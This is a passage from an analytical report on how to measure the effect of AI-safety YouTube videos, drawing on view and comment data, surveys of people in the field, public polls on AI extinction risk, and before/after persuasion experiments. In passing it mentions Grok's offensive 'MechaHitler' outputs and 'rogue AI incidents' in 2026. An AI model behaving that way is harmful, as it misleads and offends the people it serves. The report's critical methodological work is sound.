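|---|---|---|
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | about 35,000 | about 14,500 |
| Comments as a share of views | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Views per comment (calculated) | 254 | 186 |
| Likes per comment (calculated) | 10.4 | 10.8 |

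Claude gave Messinger a typical range of 0.5% to 2% for comments as a share of views, which would put the first video slightly below average. Claude's retention benchmark had seemed far too high to her, so this range may be unreliable too. The second video got more likes and comments per view. Its viewers may have cared more about it, but a video about Elon Musk is also likely to start more arguments. The first video's rates may have been lower partly because it reached many people with less interest in the subject.

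Of the people who rated the AI 2027 video, 97.3% clicked like and the rest, roughly 10,000, clicked dislike. This is a very good result, but likes and dislikes together equal only about 4% of views, and someone who lost interest after a minute probably didn't rate the video.

Some of the likes and comments also came from supporters trying to help. In their launch announcement, Messinger and Floyd told readers that liking the video and leaving a comment, "even a short one", would help more people see it. Their readers on that forum could have written only a tiny share of the 35,000 comments, but they may have written a large share of the earliest ones, which viewers have had the longest time to read and like.

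Commenters praised the videos' research, writing and visuals, as well as Floyd's presenting. One called the MechaHitler video "peak journalism". Several guessed that Floyd, or the whole AI 2027 video, was AI-generated because it seemed too perfect. These comments can help a production team judge whether its style is working, but praise for something like the lighting is not evidence that the commenter followed the case for worrying about AI.

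The complaints about the AI 2027 video were more about its content. Some viewers called it alarmist or too speculative, and some disliked its framing of AI as a contest between the US and China. Others thought it was too credulous about what AI can do, and argued that language models are only "prediction tools" that cannot lead to superintelligence. This last complaint must have come from people who were not already convinced, but it doesn't show how common they were in the audience.

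Viewers of the MechaHitler video also complained of alarmism, but many of the objections were about Musk. Some thought the video was too soft on him, and one suspected the makers had been generous for legal reasons. Others found it too hard on him, or "woke". Still others rejected its suggestion that nobody had meant to make Grok behave so badly. Messinger thought the two sides were fairly balanced and that very few people seemed angry, which she counted as a success for such a political topic.

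Complaints from both sides are only weak evidence that a video was fair. A heavily slanted video could attract them too, and the balance of complaints depends on which viewers YouTube showed the video to. Messinger also gave no counts for her themes and did not describe how she chose her examples. One comment, about the lighting in a shot of the Earth on a table, appears in her lists twice. Her summary is best read as a producer's impression after looking through many comments.

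### Story and argument in the AI 2027 video

The longer criticisms of the AI 2027 video point to a problem that comment totals would not reveal. According to Messinger, Matt Reardon's main objection was that the video did not make an argument. He thought the MechaHitler video was better in this respect. Reardon is hardly a hostile critic, since he used to work at 80,000 Hours and hosts a podcast with Messinger, *Expected Volume*, which has devoted an episode to the AI 2027 video.

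His objection matters for measurement because a viewer can enjoy a story about AI taking over, and remember every step of it, without learning why anyone expects it to happen. Watch time and the number of likes would be high either way.

When Messinger and Floyd launched the channel, they explained that they chose a story to hold the attention of people who did not yet know or trust them. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk could depend more on existing trust. One reader had the opposite intuition, arguing that a specific set of predictions requires more trust in the presenter than a general model with its assumptions and alternatives laid out.

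Messinger later made a related point in her comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post. She thought a video's value lies partly in whether people remember the gist of it, and that this might require a good story. A researcher could settle the disagreement fairly cheaply by showing some people a story and others an argument of the same length, then asking both groups what they remembered, what reasons they could give and how much they trusted the presenter.

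Another critic, commenting under Messinger's retrospective, said that the video left out three caveats that belonged in any discussion of AI 2027. The critic said that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions and that, according to other critics, its modeling choices largely determine the result whatever data go in. The critic also said that AI 2027 extrapolates from a graph by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, without giving enough weight to the graph's limitations.

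The same critic objected that the video implied more agreement among experts than there was. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Expert opinion may well have changed since then, but the complaint is about whether people who watched in 2025 came away with an accurate idea of how contested the forecast was, which a short questionnaire could measure.

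Messinger listed "too speculative" among the complaints and reported Reardon's criticism, but the retrospective doesn't answer either of them. A second commenter criticized her for this, and added that some acquaintances they had shown the video to dismissed the channel as more AI hype or doom. These acquaintances are a handful of people at most, but unlike ordinary YouTube viewers, they didn't choose the video themselves. That makes their reactions useful, because people who would normally scroll past a video like this never appear in its comments.

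Reactions elsewhere were similarly mixed. *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas website, called a video about AI 2027 "wildly speculative" and a little dramatic, then gave technical reasons for doubting the scenario, including limits on computing power. A reader of Messinger and Floyd's announcement who already knew the written scenario said the video had moved them more than the text had. That counts in the video's favor for anyone who values urgency, but it would not reassure Reardon, who was asking for reasons.

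### Coding comments systematically

Messinger suggested that analyzing comments could show how well people had engaged with a video. Percy, who makes interactive workshops, was doubtful, pointing out that the quality of YouTube comments varies wildly and that he had watched great videos without commenting. Academic researchers, mostly working on other subjects, have developed methods that deal with some of these problems.

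*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compared the keywords of YouTube videos about AI with their numbers of views, likes and comments, although it deals mainly with the videos themselves. Videos about controversial and ethical issues, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments. Highly technical and future-oriented videos tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers, and the study suggested that people may find such videos too abstract or hypothetical.

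The results don't give a clear prediction for AI alignment videos. Such videos are usually about the future and often technical, but existential risk was also among the subjects that attracted attention in the study. The results are also correlations between topics and totals, and a video can get many comments because viewers agree with it, because they think it is nonsense or because two of them are arguing.

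A researcher has to sort the comments to learn what people wrote. *AudienceView* (2024) describes a tool that does this for journalists. It groups all the comments on a channel by topic, and GPT-4 then labels each group based on a random sample of its comments. In one example, concerns about aviation safety made up 2.5% of comments and concerns about meat production 2.4%. On the AI 2027 video, 2.5% of the comments would be about 875, far more than a producer is likely to notice by scrolling. This method could have given a percentage for each of Messinger's themes.

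The tool also lists a channel's "superfans", the commenters with the most positive average sentiment among those who have written at least 200 comments. Because one person can comment many times, the number of comments, like the number of views, doesn't equal the number of people. The 35,000 comments on the AI 2027 video came from fewer than 35,000 viewers if anyone posted more than once, and possibly substantially fewer if there were long arguments in the replies.

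Sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, is another common method. *Framing Climate Change on YouTube* (2025) used it to compare how audiences responded to climate videos from richer and poorer parts of the world. The researchers checked comments by hand and chose a model that seemed to handle short, informal and sarcastic comments better than others did. They still interpreted the results only in aggregate, because comments are often brief, depend on context and may be unrelated to climate change.

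Sentiment would be especially misleading for videos about AI risk. A viewer who writes "this is terrifying and everyone needs to see it" is using a negative word to agree with the video. Another who writes "gorgeous animation, shame it's science fiction" praises the video but rejects its message. A study would need separate labels for the viewer's opinion of the video and of the risk, and people would have to check a sample of the labels by hand.

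*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* tried to assess the quality of engagement using 72,178 comments on AI-generated philosophical debates and 32,806 on engineering tutorials made by people. It sorted comments by style, and words associated with reasoning were nine times as frequent in the analytical profile as in the casual one. This comparison was a check that the sorting worked, since analytical comments should contain more such words. The same measure could show whether viewers of one AI safety video reason about it more than viewers of another.

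Such a comparison would need carefully chosen videos. The two sets in this study differ in subject and format as well as in who or what made them, and philosophical debates invite more argument than a tutorial on engines. For the tutorials, the researchers also took each channel's 15 most-commented videos, which may not be typical of the rest. Comparing AI in Context's two videos would have the same problem, because one is a forecast and the other is about a famous and divisive businessman.

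A random sample of 400 comments from a single video is enough to estimate the share expressing any given view to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Two people could label that many in a day or two and report how often they agreed. To let others check the work without republishing anyone's words, they could release only the comment identifiers and labels, and other researchers could download the text themselves. *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026), a study of comments on videos about cities, proposes this approach.

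According to the same study, its results describe a self-selected audience interested in urbanism and should not be read as a measure of public opinion. A larger sample of comments would not remove this bias, which comes from who chooses to watch and who then chooses to comment.

Comments can give a very distorted picture of what viewers thought if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers comment at different rates. Suppose 100,000 people watch a video once each, and 90,000 like it and 10,000 dislike it. If 0.3% of the satisfied viewers and 1.2% of the dissatisfied ones comment, there will be 270 favorable comments and 120 critical ones. Comments would then amount to 0.39% of views, about the same as for the AI 2027 video, and 31% of them would be critical although only 10% of viewers disliked the video. If satisfied viewers commented at the higher rate instead, the video would look more popular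 than it was. A researcher could not tell from the comments alone which of these had happened.

Creators can get more relevant comments by asking for them. Stien, a reader of Messinger's retrospective who works on evaluating animal charities, suggested that if the team wants public discussion, it could ask viewers to post their worries or questions about AI. The team would probably learn more about what viewers understood from these answers than from praise for the lighting, though only people willing to post in public would answer.

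## Surveys of people in the field and of the public

Researchers can use surveys to reach people who watch videos without commenting, and to ask what they believed beforehand or why they changed careers. Several surveys have covered how people who work on AI safety, or hope to, found the subject. Others have repeatedly measured public views on AI, showing a trend that video makers might want to attribute partly to their work.

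### Abramovitch's poll

Chen thought of Dwarkesh Patel as an AI safety YouTuber, so Abramovitch wanted to see whom other people would name. Over three days he asked roughly 50 people, wording the question in several ways, such as who their favorite AI safety creator was and which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Four were acquaintances in the field, and he met the rest at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday.

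Everyone named Robert Miles first. Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context came next, though people often called the latter just "Aric". Abramovitch didn't say whether the three people who credited Miles's videos for their careers were among the 50. If all three were, they made up 6% of the sample.

The result surprised Abramovitch, who thought Miles's view counts didn't reflect this popularity, so he gave Miles a higher audience score. He granted that his sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety. The wording of his question is a bigger problem for anyone interested in the videos' effect on careers, because he asked whom people watched or liked, and someone who changed jobs after reading a book could still have answered "Rob Miles".

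Trazzi argued that the questions heavily favored Miles. He said Miles had been more or less the only individual making AI safety videos of this kind for eight years, so asking people to name an AI safety YouTuber was close to asking them to name Miles. Trazzi still thought that 50 people naming Miles first was important data.

If Trazzi's early-mover explanation is right, people who became interested after 2025, when there were many more channels, should name Miles less often than those who became interested in 2019. Such shares can change a lot over time. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents to the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, a forum that published much of the early writing on AI risk. By 2024 the figure was in single digits.

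Trazzi also suspected Abramovitch of reasoning backwards, from "valuable people watch Miles" to "people who watch Miles are valuable". The first can be true even if few of the viewers are valuable. Suppose all 500 members of a field have watched a channel with 100,000 regular viewers. Every member would name the channel in a survey, but only one viewer in 200 would have joined the field.

### Larger surveys

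In mid-2022 the host of a podcast about alignment research asked people to rate 24 resources, including books, courses and Miles's videos. Other people promoted the survey, because respondents who knew the host was behind it might have flattered the podcast. Respondents rated only the resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on, from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely" useful), and 99 people gave usable ratings.

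Miles's videos averaged 2.7, slightly below conversations with researchers (3.1) and an introductory course (3.0). The published totals imply that about 49 people, or half the sample, rated the videos. That is far below the unanimity Abramovitch found, but still a large share for one person's videos.

The same respondents rated how likely they were to recommend each resource. Alignment professionals rated Miles's videos 3.4 out of 4 for recommending to newcomers, second only to the course, and 2.6 for recommending to their peers. This fits the idea that his videos are mainly an introduction. But the number of professionals was small, and at most about seven people paid to do technical alignment research could have rated his videos.

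Video accounts for a smaller share of answers in surveys that ask how people first heard of something. The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents to pick the one place they first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts led with 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 15.8%. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women chose a video other than a TED talk. The survey predates AI in Context, and effective altruism is a broader movement than AI safety. Some respondents who chose 80,000 Hours may have found it through a YouTuber it sponsored.

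80,000 Hours asked a similar question in its 2022 user survey, and 61% of respondents had known about effective altruism before they came across the organization. YouTube appeared only among the 14% who chose "Other", and the share who credited it was probably well below that. The staff member who skimmed those answers found that sponsored mentions by YouTubers and newsletter writers were among the most common, along with newspaper articles and the philosopher Peter Singer. The survey also asked how people had first heard of 80,000 Hours itself. Those answers would have been more useful for judging sponsorships, but many respondents missed the question, possibly because of a fault in the form.

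80,000 Hours has used surveys both to choose sponsorships and to judge them. Its staff asked readers of an effective altruism forum for their favorite channels in *Which YouTube channels do you watch*. The organization had already paid for mentions on channels such as Veritasium and Gotham Chess. The survey was a sensible way to find viewers who resemble the existing community, but it can't show whether the mentions worked. 80,000 Hours later cut its spending on YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

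Two other surveys were meant to ask more directly about conversion. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a questionnaire that would relate people's first exposure to the subject to their initial impressions and to the arguments they now found convincing. A commenter under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentioned a survey of 70 people that was basically about "what converted you", and offered to share the results privately. Such data could show how often people in the field mention video at all, so an anonymized version would be worth publishing.

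### Who answers, and what they remember

How organizers recruit respondents can decide a survey's result. AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, ran a survey in early 2021 and spread it as widely as it could. One of the organizers estimated, from the timing of the responses, that half of them came from Miles's audience. If the survey had asked about favorite YouTubers, the answers would mostly have reflected where it was advertised. The estimate is more useful as evidence of Miles's reach, since his audience seems to have doubled the number of responses.

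The EA Survey's analysts partly correct for how respondents were recruited by recounting without those who came to the survey through the source in question. When they excluded respondents referred by 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. This may overcorrect, because people who found the movement through 80,000 Hours are also more likely to see its links to the survey. The true figure for the community could be between these two figures or outside them.

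The same problem was worse in 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey. Besides advertising the survey in its newsletter and podcast, the organization emailed people who had told staff that 80,000 Hours helped them get a job, and team leads wrote personally to people their programs had affected. Those people can give useful detail about how a program helped, but their answers will lead to an overestimate of how often it helps.

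Any survey of people in the field also leaves out everyone who watched the videos but didn't join the field. This is survivorship bias, and a larger sample of the same people doesn't reduce it. To include those viewers, researchers would need to ask a wider group, such as AI researchers in general, which videos they had seen and what they did next. Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of them had heard of AI alignment.

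Application data can help check people's accounts of what influenced them. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, advertised its summer 2023 program through a mention on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. While applications were still open, it reported no massive influx from these sources. This suggests that few people in a large, friendly audience are ready to apply for a research fellowship at any given time. Those who credit Miles with their careers may still be right, since they may have watched him for years before applying anywhere.

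Survey answers also depend on memory, and a person who watched a video because a friend sent it could truthfully name either the friend or the video as what got them involved. The EA Survey let people select every factor that had been important for getting involved, and those who selected any chose 3.7 on average. If every organization on the list counted each person who selected it as a success, the total would be nearly four times the number of people.

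Miles's own history has the same complication. In *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Pour credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, with first convincing Miles to take the subject seriously. Both men could therefore reasonably claim to have influenced someone who joined the field because of Miles, but a funder who added the claims together would count that person twice.

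### How many Americans name AI as an extinction risk

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains that anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but that "technology" does not qualify. The latest post is undated, but it mentions the "rogue AI summer", so it appears to be from the second half of 2026.

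| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 6.9% | about 3 points |
| April 2023 | 12.3% | about 3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | about 4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | about 5 points |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% | about 5 points |

The increase from 6.9% to 12.3% was a growth of 78%. In its report on the second survey, the Existential Risk Observatory gave the growth as 178%, which is the second figure as a percentage of the first.

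The question stayed much the same throughout, but the setting varied. The Observatory recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and all were adults in the United States who were fluent in English. The first two figures are a by-product of the Observatory's tests of news items, and count the answers people gave before they read or watched anything. In April 2023 there were 350 participants, in seven groups of 50, but the Observatory gives 300 as the sample size for the series.

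Even with samples this small, the overall rise is much too large to be chance, but the year-to-year changes are less certain. The increase between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be zero, and the latest increase, of 10 points, could be anything from about 3 to 17. The post's title says "the curve is steepening", which may be true, but the text rightly treats this as more speculative because there are so few surveys. The author also warned that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and did not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

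The margins in the table cover only random sampling error. They don't account for differences between Prolific users and other Americans, and the Observatory doesn't describe any weighting to correct for those differences. People who do paid tasks online may well hear about AI earlier than other Americans. This would affect the trend less than the level, provided that the mix of people on Prolific hasn't changed much since 2022.

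"Aware" is also an odd word for what the question measures. Hank Green has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and leans toward thinking the idea is silly. He might well leave AI out of his three events, and the Observatory would then count him as unaware, though it would count someone who wrote "robots" after watching a *Terminator* film as aware.

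Pollsters in 2023 found that 12%, 17% or 55% of the public worried about extinction from AI, depending on how they asked. When YouGov let people pick up to three threats from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots, while 55% chose nuclear war. A Monmouth University telephone poll that year found that 55% of Americans would consider AI a threat to humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015.

There is still a good case for the Observatory's open question, because respondents can't name AI just by agreeing with the interviewer. People who are asked whether they have heard of something often say yes when they haven't. According to an analysis by the research group Rethink Priorities, which The Nonlinear Library republished as audio, 19% of Americans claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

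How much awareness is enough depends on its purpose. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* argued that if the goal was to raise awareness, it was "just about accomplished", since a quarter of the public listed AI as an existential risk. Otto, who wrote the post, thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

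### Extinction among other worries about AI

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar result from a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

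This is compatible with the Observatory's rising figures. The Observatory asked people to compare AI with nuclear war and climate change as causes of extinction, whereas Seismic asked people to rank extinction against unemployment as a reason to worry about AI. Someone who thinks that extinction is very unlikely, but that AI is its most likely cause, could name AI first in the Observatory's survey and put extinction last in Seismic's.

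The Pew Research Center's polls of more than 5,000 US adults complicate Seismic's finding. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Pew also asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words.

| Main reason for rating the risk high | Share of that group |
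|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Inaccurate information | 18% |
| Loss of control of AI | 17% |
| Misuse | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |

In Pew's survey, loss of control ranked well above job loss. The category may be broader than its name suggests, since one of the answers Yam quoted on control was about society regulating AI too slowly. Even if every answer in it was about loss of control, 17% of the 57% is just under 10% of all adults. Job loss probably ranks higher in Seismic's survey because people readily agree that it matters once someone mentions it, whereas Pew's respondents had to think of it themselves. Both results are useful to a video maker choosing a topic.

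### Crediting the trend to videos

The growth in funded AI safety videos may not explain why the Observatory's share roughly doubled between April 2024 and the latest survey, though the two coincided. The share had also nearly doubled between December 2022 and April 2023, before AI in Context existed and when far fewer people were making such videos. The Observatory attributed that earlier rise to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of the participants in every group had heard of. It attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to the summer's rogue AI incidents and the news coverage they attracted. These explanations are also guesses, but they are at least as plausible as the influence of the videos.

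By April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer described the movement, Senator Bernie Sanders had also made a viral video about superhuman AI, the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views, and political groups with large budgets were fighting over regulation. Films had shaped ideas about AI decades earlier, and Yam was struck by how many of Pew's respondents brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

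Checking whether fear of losing control rose faster than other worries may not isolate the videos' influence, because worries about AI tend to go together. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies, asked people about 16 concerns and found that a single underlying factor explained about half of the variation in their answers. People who worry about AI and jobs, for example, tend to worry about AI and plagiarism as well. This finding compares people at one time, but if concerns also rise and fall together over time, a wave of layoffs could increase the number of people who mention extinction.

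The size of a video's audience puts a rough limit on its possible effect. The AI 2027 video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and the US has about 265 million adults. If every view came from a different American adult who then began to name AI, the video would explain between three and four points of the nine-point rise from April 2024 to December 2025. If, more realistically, a third of the viewers were American adults and a quarter of those changed their answer, the national figure would rise by about 0.3 points. A pollster would need more than 300,000 people in each survey to have a good chance of detecting that rise.

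National polls are therefore unsuitable for measuring the effect of a single video, however successful. More frequent polls would help a little in measuring the effect of the whole group of channels, because they could show whether awareness jumps after a major release or after a week of bad news about AI.

A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, would be better. Researchers could ask a group about extinction risks every few months, collect their YouTube histories with permission, and compare how answers changed among people who did and did not watch the videos. The Observatory itself called for studies that follow people over time. Recruiting enough viewers would be difficult. On the assumptions above, only about 1% of adults saw the AI 2027 video, so a panel of 2,000 would include about 20 of them. Recruiting heavy YouTube users who like science and technology would make more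 sense. Self-selection would remain a problem, because people who are growing more worried about AI are also more likely to click on the videos.

Releasing videos in different countries at different times could help separate their effect from that of the news. A channel planning German and Spanish versions could release the German one a year earlier, and researchers could see whether awareness rose faster in Germany than in Spain. News from the United States would reach both countries, so much of its effect would cancel out. But with only two countries, a German political scandal about AI could distort the comparison.

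Advertising allows a stronger test, because the advertiser decides where a video appears. Researchers could randomly choose half of a large set of cities, promote a video only in those, and then survey residents of all the cities. If a quarter of adults in the chosen cities watched and one in five of those viewers began to name AI, awareness there would be five percentage points higher. Surveying about 1,500 people in each group of cities would probably be enough to detect that difference, though it would take somewhat more if people in the same city tend to answer alike. Getting a quarter of adults to watch would be expensive, and people who see the video as an advertisement may respond differently from those who choose to watch it.

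## Experiments on AI risk videos and articles

A more direct way to measure a video's effect is to question people before and after showing it to them. The Existential Risk Observatory did this in two studies of news items about AI, testing ten in December 2022 and seven in April 2023. Other researchers have tested written articles, short slogans and a public talk. Of these studies, only the Observatory's used published videos. The videos came from news channels and the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie, and one featured Elon Musk. No published experiment seems to have tested an explainer from Miles, Rational Animations, AI in Context, Species or a similar channel.

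### Ten items in December 2022

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first study, which Alexia Georgiadis wrote up for the Observatory. Its participants were 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific, and 50 of them saw each video or article. The three videos were PewDiePie's, the one featuring Musk, and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. The seven articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, The Washington Post and two Dutch newspapers.

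Before and after seeing their item, participants listed three likely causes of human extinction, as in the Observatory's awareness surveys. The Observatory counted an effect if someone named AI only afterwards, or moved it up the list. The share of such people, which the Observatory later called the conversion rate, ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item and averaged 40%. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, and their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

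"Conversion" is a strong word, since participants could count as converted by adding AI to their lists in third place, perhaps while still thinking extinction very unlikely. Even by this measure, 60% of participants were not converted, although they answered within minutes of seeing a warning about AI. Only about 7% of the Americans had named AI beforehand, so at least half of the participants probably left AI off their lists both times.

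Videos did better than articles, by a margin Otto reports as 4.8% and statistically significant. The figure apparently means percentage points in the extinction estimate. Chance differences between participants are unlikely to explain the result, since 150 people watched videos and 350 read articles. But there were only three videos, and the CNN segment did much better than most other items, so three other videos might have given a different result. All three items from Dutch newspapers were articles, so the comparison may also partly reflect differences between Dutch and American participants.

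Readers of Otto's post disagreed about why the CNN segment worked. Geoffrey Miller suggested this was because people see Hawking as a genius and politically neutral. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, and its effects were unremarkable. Most of the CNN segment is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and Kraus's own explanation was that Barrat is an excellent speaker. Kraus's objection is good, but his explanation rests on a single clip.

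Participants in the study also generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. The results may therefore not apply to AI safety channels, most of which are unfamiliar to the general public.

### Seven items in April 2023

The second study took place shortly after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. All 350 participants lived in the United States. This time, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

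| Item | Named AI or ranked it higher | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | about 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | about 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | about 11 points | 1.3 |
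| Time, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

Barten founded the Observatory, so the group was partly testing its own work, but it reported that his article was one of the two that changed the extinction estimate least.

With 50 people per item, a conversion rate of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the top four items are indistinguishable. The gap between The Economist and Fox News is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of those who saw the top four items expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% for the Fox article and 62% for the Fox video.

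The items also had very different content. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while CNN and CNBC each featured a professor arguing for a pause. A viewer could trust Fox completely and still find its video less worrying. To test the effect of trust, researchers would have to show everyone the same clip and vary only the logo.

Fox was the only outlet in this study with both an identified video and an article, but comparing them doesn't show which format works better. Their conversion rates were about the same. The video raised the average extinction estimate twice as much as the article did, but the article raised concern slightly more. They also covered different events.

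The averages don't show how unevenly people responded. The median extinction estimate moved less for CNN, both Fox items and Barten's article than for the other items, although CNN's mean rose by about nine points. A few large changes can produce this pattern. If five people out of 50 raise their estimates by 80 points and nobody else moves, the mean rises by eight points and the median may not change. It may matter to a video maker whether a video makes a few people very alarmed or many people slightly more worried.

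The Observatory also compared conversion rates with length in both studies. Longer articles tended to have higher conversion rates, as did longer videos, though the tendency was weaker. These results are little help in predicting the effect of a 33-minute film, because they are based on a handful of clips that differed in much more than length.

### Support for a pause

In a separate post on the April 2023 study, the Existential Risk Observatory reported how participants' views on a six-month pause had changed.

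| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
| AI labs should pause: yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a pause if labs don't: yes | 22% | 35% |
| Government should impose a pause if labs don't: yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

These figures are more useful than the conversion rate because they are net changes, which count people who turned against a pause as well as those who came to support it. Some people did turn against it, since the share supporting a pause by the labs fell after one of the Fox items. Support was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, rising to 54% for each.

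But those two items explicitly argued for a pause. When the researchers asked participants for the second time whether they supported a pause, the participants had just heard a professor recommend one. Some may have been convinced, and some may have repeated the only expert opinion they had heard. A better test would ask about a policy the item didn't mention, such as requiring AI companies to report accidents.

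Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rating rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and Yudkowsky's article, and by only 0.1 to 0.3 after the Fox items. This question measured turnout, so someone determined to vote against a pause could also have answered 10. The increase therefore shows greater interest in the issue but is little evidence of which side would gain.

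### How random changes can look like conversions

The conversion rate counts people who add AI to their lists or move it up, but not those who move it down or drop it, so a video with no effect can appear to convert people.

Suppose 100 people watch such a video. Twenty would never list AI, and the other 80 are so unsure about their third choice that they decide at random, with even odds, whether to list it. Before the video, 40 of the 80 list AI. Afterwards, all 80 decide at random again, and 20 of those who had listed AI drop it while 20 of those who hadn't add it. The total is still 40, but the study would count the 20 who added AI as converted and report a conversion rate of 20%, even though the video changed nobody's mind.

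People's answers do vary in this way to some extent. The Existential Risk Observatory has acknowledged that some of its participants give obviously inconsistent answers. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Otto's post, noticed that the first study treated the probability estimates in the same one-sided way, counting any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect. He suggested using the average change instead, and Otto replied that the paper reported this too. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is such an average, so random changes in both directions should largely cancel out.

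Random changes also can't explain most of the conversions in the first study. Participants count as converted only if they name AI after watching. If an item had no effect, about the same share would name AI afterwards as before, which was 6.9% among the Americans. Random changes could therefore produce a conversion rate of about 7% at most, far below the 40% the study found. In April 2023, when 12.3% named AI beforehand, the limit would have been about 12%.

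The flaw matters more now that many people already name AI. The Observatory's latest awareness figure is 34%, so random changes could in principle produce a conversion rate of up to 34%. Anyone repeating the study should subtract the people who moved AI down from those who moved it up. Otto has offered the raw data to interested readers, so one of them could make the same correction to the original results.

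### Reminders, guesses and the people on Prolific

Subtracting the falls would not remove the effect of reminding people about AI. The researchers asked what might wipe out humanity just after participants had seen a warning that AI might do so. Participants therefore had AI in mind and could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

A useful comparison would be a video about a different extinction risk, such as an asteroid strike. If 40% of its viewers added asteroids to their lists, a 40% conversion rate for an AI video would mostly mean that people list what they have just heard about. If only 10% added asteroids, the AI result would be much more impressive.

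The original results give some evidence that participants did more than repeat the topic or try to please the researchers. Roughly half left AI off their lists even after seeing the item. The difference between the best and worst items, 64% and 26%, is too large to be chance with 50 people in each group. All ten items reminded people of AI and were followed by the same questions, so the items' content or source must have made some difference.

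Another limitation is that the participants may not represent the public. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's post, warned that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The first study found larger effects among participants with a bachelor's degree than among those without one, so a sample with too many graduates could exaggerate the effect on the public. Weighting the answers by education and past vote would help, but groups of 50 are too small to weight reliably.

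Participants were also paid to finish the video or article, unlike people on YouTube. The studies estimate the effect of watching or reading something one did not choose. To predict the effect of publishing a video or article, a researcher would also need to know who would choose to watch or read it, and for how long.

### Does half of the effect last?

Neither study asked participants the same questions again weeks later. Otto wrote that, according to previous research, about half of such effects tend to persist, but did not say which research. A reader can't judge whether the same fraction applies to videos about AI without knowing what participants in that research watched and how much later they were questioned.

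The Observatory has since given its average "persistent conversion rate" as 22%, and has used this figure to estimate how many people its media work has converted. It seems to have halved the rates it measured immediately after people saw the items. Half of the first study's 40% average is 20%, and half of the second study's average, which must be between about 41% and 43%, is 20% to 22%. The figure most likely includes an assumption about persistence, although the word "persistent" implies that it was measured.

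The assumption could be too high or too low. The effect of a reminder can wear off in an hour. But a person who learns about AI risk from one video may notice later news about it and become more worried over time, in which case the immediate result would understate the eventual effect. Finding out requires following up with the same people, preferably with a comparison group, since public awareness has also been rising.

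### A talk at Harvard

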